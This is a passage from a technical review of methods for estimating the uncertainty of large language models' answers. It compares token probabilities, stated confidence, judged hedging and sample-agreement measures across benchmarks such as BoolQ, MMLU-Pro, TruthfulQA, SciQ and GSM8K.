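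| Dataset | MSP | Confidence stated once | Confidence stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 0.673 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| SQuAD (answer in a passage) | 0.836 | 0.573 | 0.746 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.841 | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.838 | 0.548 | 0.775 |

MSP ranked answers best on all four datasets, but its lead over a single stated confidence was only 0.027 on BoolQ, compared with 0.141 to 0.290 on the others. This counts against the argument that probabilities work best when one token holds the whole answer. If that were the main reason for their success, their lead should have been largest on BoolQ.

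The small lead on BoolQ may also be chance. The BoolQ results cover 500 questions for MSP and 973 for single stated confidence. A standard approximation gives the two AUROCs standard errors of about 0.027 and 0.020, so random variation could easily produce a difference of 0.027. The leads on the other datasets are much too large to be explained by chance.

Lucky guesses on yes/no questions may have lowered both scores. The model answered 79% of the BoolQ questions correctly in the MSP test. If it guessed whenever it did not know the answer, the highest possible AUROC would be about 0.87. Both scores were far below that limit, so guessing can explain only part of why they were low.

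The repeated confidence is partly a measure of agreement. Hobelsberger and colleagues added up the confidences of the answers that matched the majority and divided by the sum of all five confidences:

C = (sum of confidences for the majority answer) / (sum of all confidences)

When the model states the same confidence every time, the stated numbers cancel out and C depends only on how many answers agree. For example, if the model states 90% each time and three of the five answers agree, C is 0.6. The large improvement on GSM8K, from 0.548 to 0.775, therefore probably comes more from agreement between answers than from the model's stated confidence. On BoolQ, repetition brought no improvement.

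CoCoA, which multiplies the uncertainty from MSP by the disagreement between samples, had the highest AUROC on BoolQ, at 0.687. This was only 0.014 higher than MSP's AUROC, and CoCoA required ten more answers per question.

The comparison is less direct because the model's answers differed between the tests. On TriviaQA, for example, 61% of the answers were right in the MSP test and 50% were right when the model also had to state its confidence once, so the two scores were tested on different sets of errors. A stricter test would read the probability of each answer and then ask the model how confident it was in that same answer.

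Medical questions have attracted particular interest because a confident wrong answer could harm a patient. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, studied token probabilities as a remedy for overconfidence. In 2024, Gu and colleagues compared probabilities with stated confidence on health questions, using models with public weights such as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, they found the probabilities more accurate, especially for smaller models, though "more accurate" could refer to calibration or to ranking. This finding agrees with the results for Llama 3.2 3B and would fit the suggestion that larger models are better at stating their confidence.

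### Claims in the surveys

Surveys of the field repeat both sides of the dispute. In one sentence, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* states that verbalised confidence is better calibrated than raw token probabilities and that, according to empirical studies, token-based methods "generally yield better-calibrated uncertainty estimates" than verbalised ones. The survey cites one work for each claim and does not explain how both could be true.

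The first claim closely matches the conclusion of Tian and colleagues, who measured agreement among samples instead of raw token probabilities. Both claims are about calibration, so neither would show which score ranks answers better.

The survey reports that token-based methods can be particularly effective on multiple-choice questions and that a model's probabilities over the options are well calibrated. The work it describes is evidently the 2022 Anthropic paper on P(True). Plaut and colleagues point out that this paper mainly studied base models from a single series, and that the one fine-tuned model it briefly examined was quite miscalibrated. The paper is therefore weak support for trusting the probabilities of the chat models most people use.

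Unlike most reviews, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) includes its own benchmark. It covers seven methods and seven models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and Natural Questions. All the answers were free text, so the results cannot confirm or refute the finding about multiple choice, but they do compare probability-based scores with stated confidence on the same models.

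The information-based score was the likelihood of the generated answer, with and without written reasoning. For stated confidence, the model chose a level between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to a number. They also tested two ways of rescaling the likelihoods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong.

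Results with reasoning are available for both scores in 14 combinations of model and dataset. Neither score led in calibration, as stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in seven combinations and the likelihood had the lower ECE in the other seven. The likelihood had a modest lead in ranking, with the higher AUROC in nine of the 14.

Abbasli and colleagues are more favourable to stated confidence. They write that, on Natural Questions, combining it with reasoning often gives estimates that are better calibrated and better at detecting errors. They tested both stated confidence and likelihood on four models, and stated confidence was better calibrated on three of them. It was better at detecting errors only on Llama 3.1 8B, where AUROC was 0.560 for stated confidence and 0.520 for the likelihood with reasoning. On Mistral, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, the likelihood had the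 higher AUROC, by 0.02 to 0.04.

Temperature scaling could change which method was better calibrated. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.539 with the raw likelihood and 0.294 with stated confidence, but temperature scaling reduced the likelihood's ECE to 0.016. For Llama 3.1, however, temperature scaling raised the likelihood's ECE from 0.197 to 0.437.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Platt scaling applies one curve to every answer's score, so it should either keep the scores in the same order or reverse it. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, it should have left the AUROC at 0.833 or changed it to 0.167, but the reported value is 0.914. Something else must have changed between the two tests, perhaps the sample of questions. That change moved the AUROC by more than the differences between the two kinds of score on Natural Questions.

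## Evidence for the opposite ranking on multiple choice

Two studies found roughly the reverse of what Vashurin and colleagues concluded. On MMLU-Pro, Tao and colleagues report that a model's ordinary hedging, scored by a second model, beat both its token probabilities and its stated confidence numbers. On TruthfulQA, Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked answers best, while perplexity was close to chance. However, neither study tested the probability of the option letter alone, the score that the usual argument for probabilities is about.

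### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

Tao and colleagues took all three scores from a single response containing an explanation, a letter and a number. They prompted the model to hedge if it was unsure. The probability score was the inverse of the response's perplexity. For the hedging score, they deleted the number, gave Llama 4 Maverick the question and the rest of the response, and had it rate from 0 to 1 how certain the model seemed.

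Each model's three scores therefore refer to the same answers, which *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) describes as essential for comparing ECE or AUROC.

Averaged over all models, hedging improved on the second-best method by roughly 10% in both ECE and AUROC. The table below gives group averages for 44 of the models. It excludes compressed copies, as well as the Claude and DeepSeek models, which had no usable token probabilities available.

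| Group (number of models) | ECE: probability | ECE: number | ECE: hedging | AUROC: probability | AUROC: number | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (5) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 (5) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Grok 2 and 3 (3) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 and 4 (5) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
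| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned (4) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, base (6) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned (8) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3, reasoning mode (8) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Hedging ranked answers better than token probabilities (higher AUROC) on 38 of the 44 models, but was better calibrated (lower ECE) on only 27. On all five GPT models, token probabilities had the lowest ECE of the three scores. For GPT-4.1, ECE was 0.074 for token probabilities, 0.166 for hedging and 0.176 for stated numbers. Token probabilities also ranked answers better than hedging on six of the eight Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. The paper's claim that hedging "consistently outperforms" the other methods therefore fits the overall averages better than the results for individual model families.

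Stated numbers also had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than hedging on some of the stronger models, namely Grok 3, GPT-4.1 mini and both DeepSeek models.

Token probabilities had lower ECE than stated numbers on 31 of the 44 models, but stated numbers had higher AUROC on 31. The calibration results mostly match those of the studies that favour probabilities over stated numbers. The results differ from those studies on ranking and on whether any verbal signal can beat probabilities.

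### Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA and SciQ

Xia and colleagues tested 12 methods on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a temperature of 0.1 to generate the answer to be scored, and a temperature of 1 to generate 20 more answers for the methods that need samples. Their two multiple-choice datasets were the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 science questions from SciQ.

On TruthfulQA, the best method was asking the model to state its confidence in a second turn. Most of its high-confidence answers were correct. Perplexity and INSIDE, a method based on the model's internal states, performed close to random guessing. Rejecting the answers with the worst perplexity raised accuracy only after a large share had been rejected. Xia and colleagues suggest that listing the options removes most doubt about wording, so the remaining uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which the model can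 report. But removing doubt about wording should also make the probability the model assigns to an option's letter a better measure of uncertainty.

Perplexity was again no better than guessing on SciQ, and every other method did significantly better. Accuracy began at about 95%, and rejecting answers by perplexity lowered it immediately. P(True) did well, and rejecting answers by it raised accuracy at high rejection rates.

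Accuracy of 95% on SciQ leaves only about 50 wrong answers, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The result can't separate methods with similar scores, but it shows that perplexity was at best a weak indicator of wrong answers.

On SciQ, the average over the tokens of the original answer failed, but this isn't evidence against token probabilities in general, because P(True) is also a token probability.

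### Which tokens the probability covers

Each reference answer in both datasets consists of a letter and the full text of the option, such as "A) darwin". The solved examples in the prompt probably led the model to answer in the same form. Once the model has chosen a letter, it only has to copy the option's text, so most of the tokens used to compute the perplexity carry little information about the choice.

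Suppose a model answers two questions in this form. On the first, it gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.55, then copies the option, a long sentence, with a probability of 0.99 for each of the remaining 11 tokens. On the second, it gives its letter a probability of 0.97, then copies an unusual two-token name with a probability of 0.90 for each token.

| | Doubtful answer | Clear answer |
|---|---|---|
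| Letter probability | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Tokens in the answer | 12 | 3 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | 1.06 | 1.08 |

Perplexity ranks the doubtful answer as more certain because it averages the answer letter with 11 easily predicted tokens. In a 100-token response where the other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, raising the letter's probability from 0.55 to 0.97 increases the inverse of perplexity only from 0.984 to 0.990.

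Results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fit this account. Besides its near-chance perplexity results on TruthfulQA and SciQ, the model had an AUROC of only 0.539 when Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response. Plaut and colleagues, who used only the answer letter, measured 0.712 on its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the option probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, with stated confidence in the same answer. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an ECE of 0.059 with the option probabilities and 0.237 with stated confidence.

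Letter probabilities also did well on MMLU-Pro itself. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) had five small instruction-tuned models answer with one token, and divided the chosen letter's probability by the total probability of the valid letters they observed. They then asked each model to state its confidence in a follow-up call. Letter probabilities had a lower ECE than stated confidence on all five models, by 0.29 to 0.58.

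Qwen2.5 7B took part in both MMLU-Pro studies:

| Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | ECE: probability | ECE: stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, no explanation (Karmakar and Chatterjee) | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Whole response with explanation (Tao and colleagues) | 50.8% | 0.364 | 0.389 |

Most of the difference in the last column comes from accuracy. If the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 93% in the first study and 90% in the second. The explanation made the model right more often without making it much less confident, so its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy. On easier benchmarks, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the difference in ECE was near zero or favoured stated confidence about as often as not. The large advantage of letter probabilities on MMLU-Pro therefore comes partly from hard questions and short answers.

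The choice of tokens can't fully explain the results, because whole-response probabilities ranked answers well for Qwen3's reasoning mode. Once the explanation has determined the answer letter, any remaining sign of doubt would be in the explanation's tokens, which are included when probabilities are averaged over the whole response.

### Length normalisation and the prompt

In the constructed example, dividing by length causes the wrong ranking, and maximum sequence probability gives the correct one. The same effect may explain why perplexity did worse than maximum sequence probability on Stable LM in the MMLU tests by Vashurin and colleagues.

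Length normalisation alone doesn't explain the SciQ result, because length-normalised entropy also divides by the number of tokens and was one of the methods that clearly beat perplexity there. It averages over the 20 answers sampled at a temperature of 1, whereas perplexity used the one answer generated at 0.1, so sampling or temperature may also have mattered. Xia and colleagues did not report the letter's probability or the unnormalised probability of the scored answer, either of which would help to separate these causes.

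Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the effect of normalisation on short free-text answers. They kept each answer and its mark fixed, and replaced the length-normalised probability with the probability of the first token. This changed the difference in AUROC between stated confidence and token probability by an average of 0.026 when they read the probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, and by 0.070 when they read them under a bare question. These effects are modest, but the answers were at most 32 tokens long and contained no reasoning, so normalisation could matter more in a response with an explanation.

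Results from the same study make it unlikely that the prompt caused the conflict. For free-text answers, which score looked better often depended on the prompt under which the researchers read the probability. When the models answered SciQ and MMLU questions with a letter, changing the prompt did not change which score had the higher AUROC in any of the ten combinations of model and dataset. Tao and colleagues also read their probabilities under the prompt that produced the response, which generally gave probabilities the better results in the free-text tests.

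### Base and instruction-tuned models

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models does not seem to explain the reversal. Vashurin and colleagues tested token probabilities only on base models, so if model type were the cause, probabilities should have outperformed hedging on base models. Instead, hedging had the higher AUROC on all six Qwen3 base models, by an average of 0.17. Its advantage was smaller on the instruction-tuned versions, at about 0.09.

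Proskurina and colleagues provide a more direct test, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA. Option probabilities had the lower ECE in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and the two methods tied in the other.

Instruction tuning narrowed the calibration gap between option probabilities and stated confidence in eight of the nine pairs, and the average lead of option probabilities fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The gap narrowed partly because tuning raised the ECE of option probabilities in all nine pairs. The calibration of stated confidence improved in six. In this study, option probabilities were still better calibrated after tuning.

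Some of the stated confidences were too low, an unusual error that limits what the result shows. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 82.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only 39%. The researchers chose each answer by its probability and then asked the model to rate it, so the model was judging an answer it had not written out. A different prompt might have produced much higher confidences. The paper reports no AUROC for either score, so it doesn't show whether the low confidences ranked the answers well.

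### What the second model reacts to

The hedging score depends on the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, as well as on the model under test. Tao and colleagues concede that this causes a problem with small models, whose responses often don't follow the instructions or show no sign of uncertainty. The judge tends to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them are wrong, so hedging gets a high AUROC even if the model cannot gauge its own uncertainty.

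The results for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models fit this explanation. Agreement is the share of ten further responses that chose the same letter, and the last column shows its AUROC.

| Qwen3 model | Stated number | Hedging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
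| 30B-A3B | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| 32B | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Hedging scored 0.24 higher than stated numbers on the smallest model, but only about 0.02 higher on models of 8B parameters or more. Hedging also scored higher on the smallest model than on the largest, although the smallest answered only a quarter of the questions correctly and is unlikely to assess its own uncertainty better. Agreement improved with model size and scored well above hedging on the three largest models.

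Bad formatting alone could produce an AUROC this high. For example, the judge could give every badly formatted response the same low score and every other response the same high score, regardless of hedging. If 55% of a small model's wrong answers and 3% of its right ones were badly formatted, the AUROC would be 0.76, about the same as for Qwen3 0.6B.

The judge may also be detecting wrong answers. It is given the question, and the model used as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick, answers 78.7% of MMLU-Pro correctly when tested itself. The prompt instructs it to judge certainty only from the response, but not to ignore its own knowledge of the subject. The required format makes this more likely to matter, because the answer line may contain only a letter. The answering model can therefore hedge only in its explanation, where any mistakes in the reasoning are also visible to the judge.

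*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) is more careful on this point. It instructs the judges to rely solely on the linguistic cues in a sentence, not on outside knowledge, and averages over several judging models. The instruction can't guarantee that a judge ignores outside knowledge, but it makes the intended task clear.

Tao and colleagues tested their judge on sentences such as one saying that a named person believes it is "highly likely" that their boss owns a blue car. Its ratings rose and fell with the strength of the phrase, so it can interpret hedges. But nobody could know whether these statements are true, so the test can't show whether knowledge of the answer affects the ratings. A better check would be to delete the hedges from real responses and have the judge score them again. If AUROC stayed high, the judge must have been using something other than the hedges.

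Bad formatting and the judge's knowledge would both help hedging most on weak models, so the trend with model size doesn't distinguish between them. Neither rules out that hedging carries real information. GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.781 with hedging and 0.712 with stated numbers, and it is less likely than a very small model to produce badly formatted responses.

### Responses left out of the results

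Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average, but the share varied by model. For Qwen3 0.6B, they excluded up to 5,000 of about 12,000 questions. Reasoning models sometimes ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

The researchers drew random subsets of GPT-4.1 mini's responses, balanced by subject, to check whether smaller samples are reliable. ECE and AUROC were stable once a subset contained at least half the questions. But the excluded responses are not a random sample, because a model is more likely to run out of tokens on a hard question. Leaving out unfinished responses therefore probably removes many answers that would have been wrong.

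The paper's discussion gives Qwen3 235B-A22B an accuracy of 67% in reasoning mode, but its full results list 88.0%. The lower figure may count excluded responses as wrong. If so, about 24% of this model's responses are missing from its ECE and AUROC.

Even if all three scores cover the same remaining responses, exclusions can indirectly favour one method when the methods would have performed differently on the missing responses. Exclusions also hide a practical weakness of verbal scores, because a system can read token probabilities even when the model states no usable confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that whether a model states a usable confidence can depend on the prompt's wording. With one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment task, although it often did so with other prompts. They left out any combination of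 model, dataset and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the confidences were readable, so their averages for stated confidence also omit the worst cases.

A system could treat a missing confidence as maximum uncertainty. If most answers without a confidence are wrong, this would improve the ranking of stated confidence, so excluding them may have put stated confidence at a disadvantage. Neither study reports results with the missing responses included.

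### The studies side by side

The table covers the main comparisons on multiple-choice questions, along with the one on BoolQ's yes/no questions.

| Study | Models | Tokens behind the probability | Compared with | Metric | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashurin and colleagues, MMLU | 2 base | Letter and any text after it | Agreement, P(True) | PRR | Probability |
| Vashurin and colleagues, MMLU | 3 instruction-tuned | Not tested | Stated confidence against agreement | PRR | Stated confidence on two, tie on one |
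| Hobelsberger and colleagues, BoolQ | 1 instruction-tuned | "Yes" or "no" | Stated number | AUROC | Probability, within chance |
| Proskurina and colleagues, three datasets | 3 base, 3 instruction-tuned | Options, rescaled | Stated number | ECE | Probability, with one tie |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee, MMLU-Pro | 5 instruction-tuned | Letter, rescaled | Stated number | ECE | Probability |
| Tao and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 80 of all types | Whole response | Judged hedging | ECE, AUROC | Hedging on average |
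| Tao and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 44 of the 80 | Whole response | Stated number | ECE | Probability on 31 |
| Tao and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 44 of the 80 | Whole response | Stated number | AUROC | Stated number on 31 |
| Xia and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 1 instruction-tuned | Probably letter and option text | Stated confidence | AUROC | Stated confidence |
| Xia and colleagues, SciQ | 1 instruction-tuned | Probably letter and option text | P(True) | AUROC | P(True) |

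The table best supports the choice of tokens as the explanation. Probabilities did well when researchers read them from the answer letter or the options, but usually ranked answers worse than verbal scores when averaged over longer text. Length normalisation is part of the same explanation, since it matters only when the score covers more than one token. The table gives little support for model type as a cause, because probabilities sometimes did better than verbal scores and sometimes worse with both base and instruction-tuned models.

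However, the comparisons differ in metric as well as in which tokens' probabilities they use. The two studies that compare letter or option probabilities with stated numbers on lettered questions report only ECE, while most of the comparisons in which probabilities do worse use AUROC. Only the BoolQ comparison evaluates a one-word probability by AUROC, and its result could be due to chance. None of these studies shows that letter probabilities rank answers better than stated confidence when there are four or more options.

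The effects of the judge and the missing responses also remain untested. One experiment could address all these gaps by taking the letter's probability, the whole-response probability, a stated number and a hedging score from the same responses. It would need to report both ECE and AUROC, score the hedging with and without the hedges, and count the responses with no readable confidence.

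## Free-text answers and answers with reasoning

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model can word the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model is certain that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, but splits its probability evenly over five wordings, such as "George Eliot" and "It was George Eliot". Its maximum sequence probability (MSP) is then 0.2. On another question, it splits its probability evenly between two names, each with a single wording, so its MSP is 0.5. The first answer gets the lower MSP even though the model is more certain of it. Adding up the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning would give 1.0 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second.

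Uncertainty is harder to quantify when an answer includes reasoning, because most of the tokens are part of the reasoning and the model may reach a different conclusion on another attempt. Sampling-based measures address both problems by comparing several complete answers.

### Measuring agreement between answers

The simplest sampling-based measure is answer frequency, the share of samples that give the same answer. If grouping ten samples by meaning gives groups of six, three and one, the most common answer has a frequency of 0.6.

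Semantic entropy also uses the other groups. The method samples several answers and has a natural language inference (NLI) model check, for each pair, whether each answer implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into the same group. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares q_m:

H = −Σ_m q_m log q_m

For groups of six, three and one, this gives 0.90 nats. The original version also requires token probabilities. As Vashurin and colleagues implement it, with K samples and groups C_m, the formula is:

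U_SE = −Σ_m (|C_m| / K) × log(total probability of the answers in C_m)

The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length, so this version can rate long answers as uncertain even when they all agree.

Measures based on a similarity graph avoid sorting answers into strict groups. An NLI model gives each pair of answers a similarity S_ij between 0 and 1, and DegMat subtracts the average similarity from one:

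U_DegMat = 1 − (1/K²) × Σ_i Σ_j S_ij

If answers in the same group have a similarity of 1 and answers in different groups have a similarity of 0, DegMat for groups of six, three and one is 1 − 46/100 = 0.54. If the six answers are "in 1871", the three are "in the early 1870s", and the similarity between them is 0.5, DegMat falls to 0.36. A method with strict groups would still count these as two different answers.

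The table compares the three measures on ten samples, again with similarities of 0 or 1:

| Sizes of the groups | Answer frequency | Semantic entropy (nats) | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.60 |

All of these scores depend on the sampling temperature. If a model gives four one-token answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the expected frequency of the top answer from 0.55 to 0.75. Lamb and colleagues found that the fixed temperatures common in earlier work gave poorly calibrated confidence, and that fitting one temperature on held-out questions improved both calibration and discrimination. Fitting a single temperature worked better than learning a separate one for each token position, which they argue can overfit to filler words.

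### Combining probabilities with agreement

Hybrid measures use both kinds of information. CoCoA multiplies the MSP uncertainty of the answer y by its average disagreement with the samples y_k:

U_CoCoA = U_MSP(y) × (1/K) × Σ_k (1 − s(y, y_k))

Here s is the similarity of two answers. In the *Middlemarch* example, the MSP uncertainty is 0.8 but the samples agree in meaning, so the product is 0. For the question with two equally likely names, the product is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. CoCoA therefore correctly ranks the *Middlemarch* answer as less uncertain.

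Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) adjusts the model's probabilities. It removes each token in turn, measures how much the answer's meaning changes, and gives more weight to the tokens whose removal changes it most. It then raises the probability of each sampled answer, with a larger increase when the other samples are more probable and more similar to it.

### Results by answer length

Vashurin and colleagues' breakdown by output length also includes sampling-based measures, and it pools question answering with translation and summarisation. The table gives prediction rejection ratios (PRRs) for their two base models, with about the same number of outputs in each length group. They scored output quality with AlignScore, a model that compares each output with a reference answer.

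| Length in characters | MSP | Claim-conditioned probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

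DegMat stays between 0.56 and 0.78 at every length, while MSP falls to 0.26 on the longest outputs. The researchers therefore recommend sampling-based measures for longer outputs.

However, the pooled figures probably exaggerate how well DegMat finds errors in long outputs. On summaries alone, its PRR was 0.30 for both models, and on translations alone it was 0.21 to 0.31, far below the pooled 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters. Quality scores averaged at most 0.07 for summaries and at least 0.81 for translations. A measure can therefore get a high pooled PRR just by rating summaries as more uncertain than translations, and it is likely to do so because a text has many possible summaries.

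Results for individual question sets avoid this problem. Each cell gives the PRR for Stable LM 2 12B, then for Mistral 7B:

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.35, 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.24, 0.29 | 0.55, 0.64 | 0.43, 0.31 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.21, 0.29 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.42, 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.48 |
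| SAR | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.40, 0.50 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.48 |
| DegMat | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.67 | 0.27, 0.34 |

On the short free-text answers of CoQA and TriviaQA, DegMat beat MSP by 0.02 to 0.09, a modest gain for a method that needs several answers instead of one. Semantic entropy did worse than MSP in all four cases. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, DegMat did worse than MSP on both models. DegMat compares whole solutions, so it may treat two sound solutions as different because their steps differ, or two similar solutions as the same even though their final numbers differ.

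Sampling had a clearer advantage over stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the sampling measure that estimates the number of different meanings had PRRs of 0.54 to 0.60 across the instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for each model's best stated confidence. On CoQA, the ranges were 0.26 to 0.34 for the sampling measure and 0.15 to 0.28 for stated confidence.

### TriviaQA, GSM8K and SimpleQA

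Xia and colleagues also found that agreement between answers worked best on TriviaQA and GSM8K for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On TriviaQA, the average NLI similarity between answers had the highest AUROC, and a version of semantic entropy that uses only the number of answers in each group had the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Perplexity and stated confidence did poorly. Using either score to reject more than half the answers lowered accuracy from its level at the halfway point.

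The same agreement measures and the original semantic entropy performed best on GSM8K. For both NLI similarity and the original semantic entropy, the fifth of answers rated most certain were all correct. INSIDE, which uses the model's internal states, did worse than random guessing.

NLI similarity performed well on GSM8K, which seems to conflict with the poor result for DegMat, which also uses NLI similarity. However, the models and competing methods differed. Xia and colleagues tested perplexity but not MSP, which ranked answers well on both datasets in Hobelsberger and colleagues' tests. The results of Xia and colleagues therefore show that agreement can beat perplexity, but not that it beats every score computed from a single answer's probabilities.

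The ranking reversed on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were hard for leading models in 2024. Stated confidence and P(True) had the highest AUROCs. Rejecting answers by NLI similarity or by the counting version of semantic entropy did not improve accuracy. Length-normalised entropy had the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve, because accuracy kept rising after 80% of the answers had been rejected.

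Xia and colleagues suggest that agreement measures fail when a model's lack of knowledge is too great. But a model that guesses at random should give varied answers, which these measures would detect. The failure makes more sense if the model often repeated the same wrong name or refusal. The result may also be noisy, since a small model probably answered few of these questions correctly. Counting how often wrong answers agreed would help decide between these explanations.

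### The sequence-level experiment

Müller and colleagues ran a much larger test of answers with reasoning. They used 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models and left out base models, which often failed to follow the task. They took 250 questions from each of eight datasets. Five were multiple choice: MMLU, two parts of ARC, SciQ and GPQA. The other three required a numerical answer: GSM8K; SVAMP, which adds distracting details to simple arithmetic problems; and SciBench, a set of university-level science problems.

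For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately and judged it correct or incorrect. This prevents a preference for a particular letter from affecting the result, and makes the task more like answering an open question. With ten samples per prompt, each multiple-choice set produced 10,000 responses per model and each arithmetic set produced 2,500. The researchers halved the number of responses for one expensive combination of model and dataset, which brought the total to 685,000.

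They scored every response with four methods:

| Method | How it scored a response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency | Share of the ten samples with the same answer | Best calibrated |
| Stated confidence | Probability stated in a follow-up reply | Mostly unrelated to correctness |
| P(True) | Probability of the label for "True" in a follow-up prompt | Unrelated to correctness |
| Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) | Product of the values for all tokens | Close to 0 on long responses |

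Answer frequency rose with accuracy on both kinds of question, and samples disagreed more on the harder sets, such as GPQA and SciBench. Stated confidences were mostly high and took only a few values. In the instruction-tuned models, they were not meaningfully related to correctness. They tracked correctness slightly better in reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA and SciBench. P(True) was close to 1 for most responses from several models, the same polarisation that affects label probabilities.

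CCP failed mainly because it multiplies a value for every token, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, the product of 500 values of 0.99 is about 0.007. Errors by the NLI model made this worse, since one wrong judgement can sharply lower the product. Including words that carry little meaning, such as "the", also made it worse.

Some of these results depend on how the experiment scored responses. If the model judges a multiple-choice option "correct" in seven of ten samples and "incorrect" in three, the seven responses get a frequency of 0.7 and the other three get 0.3. Only one of the two judgements can be right, so the accuracy at 0.3 is always one minus the accuracy at 0.7. When the samples split evenly, exactly half the responses are right. The scoring method therefore guarantees part of the good calibration on multiple choice. The arithmetic questions, which have many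 possible answers, are stronger evidence that answer frequency is well calibrated.

CCP is poorly calibrated in these results, but it may still rank answers well, because a calibration plot puts all values near 0 into one bin and hides their order. On GSM8K, CCP had a PRR of 0.53 with Mistral, the highest of any method Vashurin and colleagues tested on that model. Rescaling CCP on marked answers might make it usable as a confidence score for long responses.

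The finding that probabilities work best on multiple-choice questions comes mainly from replies without reasoning. But when models in this experiment reasoned about each option, neither CCP nor stated confidence was reliable. Müller and colleagues did not test MSP or perplexity here, so the result does not cover all information-based measures.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

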